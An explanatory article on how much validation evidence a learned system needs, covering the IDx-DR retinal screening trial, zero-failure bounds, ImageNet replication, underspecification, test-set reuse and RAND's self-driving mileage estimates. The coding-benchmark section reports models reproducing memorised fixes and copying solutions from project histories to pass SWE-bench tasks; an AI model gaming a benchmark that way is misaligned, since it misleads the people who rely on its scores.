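# How much validation is enough before deploying a learned system

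## What validation evidence is and what "enough" means

Validation means gathering evidence, before or during use, that a system performs acceptably in the conditions where people will use it. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, depend on this evidence more than ordinary software does. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal proofs do not scale to large neural networks, so checking one means testing it. Testing has no natural end, so a regulator, hospital or company has to decide when to stop.

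In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made such a decision about IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. No doctor needs to review the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main evidence, a developer-funded trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care offices. Office staff with four hours' training took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre graded better images of the same eyes. The reading centre found the condition in 198 patients, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity (share of true cases detected) of 87%. It cleared 556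 of the 621 patients without the condition, a specificity (share of non-cases cleared) of just under 90%.

The software missed 25 people who had the disease, and the FDA still authorised it. The trial's format remains in use. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system in over 1,200 patients.

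### Terms

The word "validation" has two meanings. Machine learning developers use a validation set to tune a model, while in medicine validation means testing the finished model, which is the sense relevant to release. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace the two usages and point to a well-known 2016 paper on retinal images whose "validation set" was what engineers call a test set. A team that later reproduced the work had to rename the set.

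A held-out test set is a set of examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate performance. It is usually the cheapest evidence to get. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points above its result in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's stricter reference standard, since its graders saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. They also cite the trial's less skilled photography and less selected group of patients.

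Those last two causes are part of the context, which is all the circumstances in which the system acts on one occasion, including the place, time, user, equipment and earlier events. The operating domain is the range of contexts for which someone declares the system fit. Driving and aviation engineers call it the operational design domain. For example, the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

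Exposure is the amount of operation that testers have observed, measured in this trial as 819 patients with usable results and in other fields as miles, hours or queries. Coverage is the share of the operating domain that testing has reached, under a stated way of dividing and weighting it. The trial covered the whole domain if it is divided by sex, but not if it is divided by race, sex and clinic together, because the 12 Asian patients could not cover all 20 combinations of sex and clinic.

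Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of contexts in which a system is tested and the mix in which it is used. The National Academies, who define the shift relative to the training data instead, give the example of an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used on veterans or people in rural areas. Temporal validation tests for shift with data from a later period than the training data. Spatial validation, called geographic validation in medicine, uses data from places or sites that didn't supply the training data. The IDx-DR trial ran at ten sites from January to July 2017, so it provides more evidence about shift between places than about shift over years.

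### What has to be fixed before evidence can be enough

Whether validation evidence is enough depends on which failure matters, how often it can be allowed to happen, how sure the decision-maker needs to be, and which contexts the claim covers. If any of these is left open, the same data can support opposite conclusions.

Measured performance depends on what counts as a failure. A missed case of retinopathy clearly does, but the software also returned no result for 33 patients because their images were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses lowers sensitivity from 87% to 83% (173 of 208). The label tells clinics to send such patients to an eye specialist, so excluding them is defensible as long as clinics do so. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compares the software with ophthalmologists' examinations and reports that sensitivity and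 specificity both fell when patients with no image or an unanalysable one were included. The software also did not flag 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but none of the six counts as an error because the definition of failure does not cover glaucoma.

The target for tolerable performance was 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, these figures reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of patients the trial expected to enrol, so the practical limits of testing helped to set the standard. Whether an error rate is tolerable also depends on the care patients would get without the system. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule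 of eye examinations. A 13% miss rate looks tolerable by comparison, but it might not in a clinic where every patient already sees a specialist.

The trial's statistical plan required it to reject a sensitivity below 75%, with a 2.5% chance of error. The observed sensitivity was 87.4%, with a lower confidence limit of 81.1%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software catches more than three-quarters of cases. The best estimate is above 85%, but a true sensitivity somewhat below 85% remains quite possible because the lower limit is below that figure.

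The contexts in the test closely matched those in the claim. The trial protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, specifies the same kind of patient and the same camera as the eventual authorisation.

### The zero-failure bound

A few hundred patients could be enough to validate IDx-DR because the tolerable miss rate was high. When a failure can kill, the tolerable rate is far lower, and testers hope to see no failures at all. Even if they see none, the true failure rate may be above zero, and a short calculation gives how high it could plausibly be.

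Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in one trial. It succeeds in that trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent trials it succeeds every time with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The zero-failure bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record has sunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

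*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95 out of 100 tests of length *n* would show at least one failure, so a test with no failures puts the rate below 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons and credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They suggest it for *n* above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

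| Failure-free trials | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% (1 in about 333) | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% (1 in about 33,000) | 30 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% (1 in about 33 million) | 0.03 |

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, because the 3 becomes about 4.6. If any test fails, a different, wider bound applies.

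A small sample with no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Eypasch and colleagues applied the formula to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The highest injury rates compatible with those records ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. IDx-DR caught all 16 patients in its trial with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but by the exact version of the formula, that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 17%. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports 100% sensitivity for sight-threatening conditions from six cases, with a confidence interval that reaches down to 54% (the interval is two-sided, which makes it wider than the one-sided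 bound above).

The bound is a worst case, so it makes a poor estimate. Suppose an old system has run 100,000 trials and its replacement has run 1,000, with no failures in either. Comparing their bounds makes the replacement look a hundred times as dangerous, though the only known difference is the length of the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in this way when they are used in later predictions or decisions. It favors combining the test with whatever else is known about the system and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into those predictions or decisions. That is sound advice where there is solid prior knowledge, but people may disagree about what is already known about a new kind of system.

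### When the bound does not hold

The arithmetic depends on four assumptions, and the IDx-DR record has something to teach about each.

The trials must be independent. Repeated observations of one patient, road or day tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them can provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent trials, called the effective sample size. The FDA's rule for retinal software requires developers to justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent. The IDx-DR trial scored patients rather than eyes.

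The mix of contexts in testing must also match the mix in use. This fails when testers choose convenient contexts, or when the mix changes after release. The IDx-DR investigators deliberately departed from the natural mix to find enough people with the disease. They recruited 319 participants by looking for people with raised blood sugar, then corrected the specificity figure to account for this.

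A validation study can miss a system's failures if its reference standard makes the same errors, because those errors are then recorded as successes. Nineteen patients in the trial had macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, that showed on a cross-sectional scan. The reading centre identified it in only 6 of them from photographs alone. If photographs had been the only standard, software could have missed the other 13 without the errors being counted, unless the images showed some other damage. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19.

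Finally, the system must stay the same, because a software update or a new camera can turn old results into evidence about a different system. During the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm kept the system locked so that its developer could not access it. For version 2.3, a 2022 filing on the Innolitics site reports a retrospective study of 850 participants from the original trial, with a sensitivity of 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the old version. Changing the camera required testing on new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial at eight primary-care sites in 2023, for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and captures less of the retina.

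### An average rate and every context

Even when all four assumptions hold, the bound applies only to an average over the mix of contexts tested. People who decide on a release often want to know that the system works in every context in its domain. The bound can hold even if the system fails badly in some of those contexts.

A driving system might fail every time it is used in low sun on a wet road, and at no other time. If one use in 1,000 happens in those conditions, its average failure rate is 0.1%. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen uses has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never including them. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%, even though the system always fails in those conditions.

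Training tends to produce this pattern because, as the National Academies explain, learning methods reach a low overall error rate by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The Academies conclude that current learned components cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

The IDx-DR investigators found no significant effect of age, sex, race or clinic on sensitivity, and somewhat higher specificity in patients over 65. These results are reassuring about large groups, but with only 12 Asian patients, the study could have missed a large difference in that group. Of the patients who dropped out of the analysis, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those who stayed in. The 87% sensitivity figure is therefore weakest as evidence about patients whose eyes are hardest to photograph.

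A claim about each context takes far more trials to support. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% in each of 200 types of context, testers need 1,000 failure-free trials of each type, or 200,000 in all. They need more if the 95% confidence must hold for all 200 types at once. If they sample ordinary use at random, they will need about a million trials to get 1,000 of a type that makes up one use in 1,000.

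The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, calls for evidence on all "defined operating scenarios". The evidence required therefore depends on how the scenarios are defined. No context recurs in every detail, so testers have to group contexts into types and assume that a system that handles some examples of a type will handle the rest. The National Academies describe this as assuming smoothness between examples. This grouping also assumes that the examples vary in all the ways that matter, which the National Academies believe nobody can check before deployment.

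## What a held-out test score leaves open: image classifiers and coding benchmarks

Accuracy measured on a large held-out test set has little sampling error. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way. But that interval applies to the deployed system only if new examples resemble the test examples, the deployed model is the one that was tested, and nobody used the test set to shape the model. Researchers have checked each of these conditions, mostly on image classifiers and more recently on models that write software.

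### Rebuilding two test sets

By 2019, researchers had measured progress in image recognition on the same two datasets for about a decade. ImageNet consists of photographs from Flickr, which a classifier must sort into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". CIFAR-10 has ten classes and much smaller pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew images from the same sources, restricted the Flickr search to a similar period, and reused the original labelling instructions. This gave them 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images that no developer had tuned a model on.

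Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

On a more lenient ImageNet measure, which allows five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the field.

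The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so a model that had scored 80% would score about 69%, and one that had scored 70% would score about 58%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this result as surprising, because the researchers had expected years of benchmark reuse to cause serious overfitting.

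A stable ranking helps a researcher choose the better of two methods, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how accurate it is. If release required 80% accuracy, the best ImageNet model would pass on the old images and fail on the new ones, even though it would still rank among the best available.

### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues considered several explanations for the 11-point drop. Chance could not produce one that large with 10,000 images. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy, which is evidence against overfitting to the old test set. Overfitting was more plausible than chance, since developers had been adjusting their models to that set for years, but it should have affected the newest models most because they had been through the most rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot exclude a form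 of overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

The remaining explanation was distribution shift, which Recht and colleagues could test using the labelling process. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had picked the candidate images that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the version that matched the original test's selection frequencies, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the version with images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images. The choice of version therefore changed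 accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range among all the neural networks they tested that were more accurate than AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so selection frequency was a noisy measure. Some hard images in the Flickr pool received high selection frequencies by luck and entered the new test as matches for easier originals. When 40 fresh workers judged each image, they picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop.

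Their correction makes the classifiers look less fragile than the original study did. It also means that a careful team trying to reproduce a test set accidentally made it noticeably harder. Finding the reason took over a year. A classifier probably has no single accuracy on "ImageNet photographs", because its accuracy depends on how people selected the photographs. The same problem arises when a developer describes an operating domain only in words.

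### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Recht and colleagues tested the same models on different images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) instead trained the same model many times, using the same data and method each time. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test set but behave differently elsewhere.

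One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and *D* separately. If the rate is 0.2, an infectious period of ten days with β = 0.3 fits the data, and so does a period of four days with β = 0.45. About 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case, and about 12% in the second. A forecaster could not determine which peak to expect by doing more testing on early data.

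A neural network has millions of adjustable values, many of which its training data do not determine. The trained model therefore also depends on arbitrary choices. Developers control many of these choices with a random seed, a number that determines, for example, the network's starting values and the order in which it receives examples.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. The copies differed much less on some other tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection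 of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger classifier trained on far more data also varied more on some altered images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 on low-contrast images.

The pixelated images are an extreme case, because nobody would release a classifier that is right 20% of the time. In an experiment closer to a real release decision, researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller sample (287 cases against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). The probabilities from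 two of the copies were equally trustworthy on the familiar cameras but clearly not on the new one. The evidence is modest, with only ten copies and one new camera type, but it supports the FDA's decision to authorise IDx-DR for a single camera model.

Distribution shift alone would not produce this pattern. If images from the new camera were simply harder to classify, the scores of all ten copies should have dropped by similar amounts. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, is evidence about one trained model and not about the method that produced it. A system retrained on the same data may therefore get the same test score but behave differently in contexts the test did not cover.

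The problem has persisted in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a language model adapted to transcribe speech. The runs' word error rates (roughly, the share of words a system gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who chose the run with the best LibriSpeech score would have released the one that did worst on Common Voice.

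Larger models may reduce the problem. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike, but the smaller models' did not. Agreement was weakest on infrequent words, which is a problem for validation because test sets also cover rare inputs worst.

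### How many labels a reused test set needs

A test score is an unbiased estimate of a model's performance only if the model does not depend on the test examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. Developers more often test a model, change it and test it again. Statistical theory gives a test set size that keeps the score reliable even with this repeated testing.

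Let *A* be a model's true accuracy and *Â* its accuracy on *n* randomly chosen, labelled examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average is to stray from its true value. It gives

P(*Â* − *A* ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²)

where ε is the overestimate the developer is willing to tolerate. Let δ be the largest acceptable chance of a worse overestimate. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

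*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula in a tool that automatically tests every new version of a model. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, ln(1/δ) is 9.21, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 46,000 labels. Guarding against underestimates as well raises this to about 49,500. Under the zero-failure bound, only about 920 error-free examples are needed to put an error rate below 1% at the same confidence.

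Suppose the developer wants to test 32 models and has fixed all of them in advance. The chance that at least one score overstates its model's accuracy by more than the tolerance is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, so it stays below δ if each individual chance is below δ/32. Putting δ/32 into the formula gives about 63,000 labels. Testing 32 models instead of one requires only 38% more labels, because the number of labels grows logarithmically with the number of models.

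The developer needs more labels if they learn after each test whether the model passed and use that result to design the next model. The choice of models then depends on the test set, so a guarantee for 32 fixed models no longer applies. Renggli and colleagues deal with this by counting the possible sequences of results. Thirty-two pass-or-fail results can occur in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) sequences, and each could lead the developer to a different model. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, so δ/32 becomes δ/2^32, and the formula gives about 157,000 labels.

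That is still far fewer than the roughly 2 million labels needed to give each model a fresh test set. The advantage disappears if the developer sees exact scores, which public benchmarks usually report. A score on *n* examples can take *n* + 1 values, so there are far more possible histories, and the same counting argument then requires about 2.3 million labels.

Whether a team can collect this many labels depends on how long each one takes. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can produce 30,000 to 60,000 labels in a day at two seconds each, but specialists grading retinal photographs could not work that fast. Accepting an error of five points instead of one reduces the number of labels needed from 157,000 to about 6,300, though five points would be too coarse for many medical uses.

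### Why reuse has often done less damage

Researchers had adapted their models to ImageNet's usual 50,000-image test set for years. The rebuilt test showed no sign that newer models had gained more from this than older ones, although the worst-case theory gave reason to expect inflated scores. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants see their scores on one test set while they work and a separate test set decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

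Part of the reason may be that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. The worst-case calculation treats every model as a new chance to score well by luck. If two models fail on nearly the same images, a test set that happens to overstate the accuracy of one will overstate the other's too, so the second model adds little risk. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10 resembled each other to a similar degree.

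Developers' habits may also limit overfitting. If they build only on models that beat the previous best and ignore the rest, they extract much less information from the test set than the theory allows for. Theoretical work also finds that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. Mania and colleagues expect several of these explanations to be true at once.

None of this is a guarantee for a new system. A test for one disease has only two possible answers, so it lacks the protection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes may provide. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) re-examined data from many automated searches for the best training settings. About 40% showed some overtuning, meaning that the search replaced a better setting with one that only looked better on the data used for selection. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning directly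 on the test set as common practice and notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect on a widely used benchmark.

### When the answers are public

Contamination, in which a model trains on the test examples themselves, exposes the whole test set at once, whereas repeated testing leaks information about it slowly through scores. Similarity between models does not protect against contamination. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small language models deliberately trained on public test items scored highly on a well-known leaderboard without any meaningful ability to generalise.

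Contamination also happens unintentionally, as with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must write a change that passes a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It quickly became a standard measure of coding ability.

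In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Most often, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. OpenAI picked tasks that models had trouble solving, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

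GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each reproduced all or part of the original fix or the task's wording for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its identification number. This is convincing evidence that all three had trained on some of the material, but it does not show how much that training raised their scores. Because faulty tests lower scores while such training raises them, nobody can say whether a score of 80.9% is too high or too low.

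OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning had found much less contamination. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI retracted it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, following an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

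The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound one gives a score of only 70%, so the best model must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete solutions. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or found the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

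*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the full benchmark, which estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range may be lower than OpenAI's because it leaves out tests that are too lenient. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for evaluation, and it has invested in keeping such tasks private. Private tasks are harder to train on by accident, but outsiders can't audit them as they did SWE-bench Pro.

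## How many failure-free miles: the RAND calculation for self-driving cars

A self-driving car needs a much longer test than an image classifier, because its most serious failures are very rare. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

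### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Their first calculation is the zero-failure bound, with each mile as a trial. At the human death rate, the number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car that is 20% safer has only a 9% chance, and a car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a minimum and calculate how far cars must drive if some deaths occur.

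After *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error on the death rate is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the death rate of human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Another calculation is for cars whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and these cars about 99. The difference of 25 is about two and a half times the random variation in a count of 99 (its square root, about 10). That gives the test an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' death rate is only 5% lower, the test requires 215 billion miles.

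Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, and the journal article version both give a figure of 5 billion miles as well as 11 billion for the same 20% improvement. A 5-billion-mile test has only an even chance of detecting the improvement, so 11 billion is the better figure for planning a test. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes the 5 billion and objects that the calculation relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection has little force when 99 deaths are expected during the test, but it does apply when only a few are expected.

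The human benchmark is uncertain too. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers ten years from now. The figure also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Excluding them lowers the human rate and increases the number of miles the test requires.

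### When someone dies during the test

If a death occurs during the test, the zero-failure bound no longer applies, but the same reasoning gives a wider one. Let *m* be the number of deaths that a car at the highest tolerable rate would cause, on average, over the whole test. The chance that such a car causes no deaths is e^(−*m*), and setting this to 5% gives *m* = 3.0, the numerator in the 3/*n* rule. The chance that it causes at most one death is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* = 4.7. For at most two deaths the condition is

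e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05,

which gives *m* = 6.3. Dividing by the human death rate turns these values into miles. A developer needs 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, or about 580 million with two.

These distances assume that the developer fixed the length of the test in advance. Suppose instead that the developer plans to stop at 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after one death, and to 580 million after a second. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver then has three chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 9%. The extra chances weaken the guarantee, much as reusing a test set does. A regulator can prevent this by agreeing on the stopping rule beforehand and accounting for the extra chances.

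### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers had met the same problem decades earlier with conventional software. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted safety requirement is that catastrophic failure conditions in a civil airliner should occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

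Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a direct test would take. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

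Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest seldom cause trouble. Reliability growth models are statistical formulas for projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs, assuming that the early trend would continue perfectly. For the program they discuss in most detail, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

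Littlewood and Strigini then ask what a period of failure-free running says about the future. The answer depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose the tester knows almost nothing and treats every possible failure rate λ as equally likely. A system with rate λ survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), so after *t* failure-free hours the tester's belief about λ has the density *t*e^(−λ*t*). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λ*s*) over that belief:

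∫ *t*e^(−λ*t*) e^(−λ*s*) dλ = *t*/(*t* + *s*), with λ running from zero to infinity.

A system that has run for some time without a failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. To have a 95% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 19,000 hours without a failure.

The exact odds depend on which prior the tester uses to represent ignorance. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the 50% chance to 71%. Under either prior, a few thousand hours of testing falls far short of supporting a claim about a billion hours.

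Statistical testing can still work for less demanding targets. About 4,600 failure-free demands are enough to show, at 99% confidence, that an emergency shut-down system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For cars, at an average of 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours. That rate is far higher than the airliner target allows, but deaths are still too rare for a small fleet to measure it.

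### Counting injuries and crashes instead

The simplest way to shorten the test is to count events that happen more often than deaths, such as injuries or crashes. Kalra and Paddock give the distances for all three.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
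| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, when it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars could drive 3.9 million miles in two months. But estimating deaths from injuries requires an assumption about how the two are related. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars have half as many injuries per mile but each injury is twice as likely to be fatal, they kill as many people per mile as human drivers do. This could happen because a computer that never gets distracted may avoid most low-speed collisions but still fail to recognise a pedestrian on a fast road. An injury count is good evidence about injuries, but it supports a claim about deaths only to the extent that the crashes are similar.

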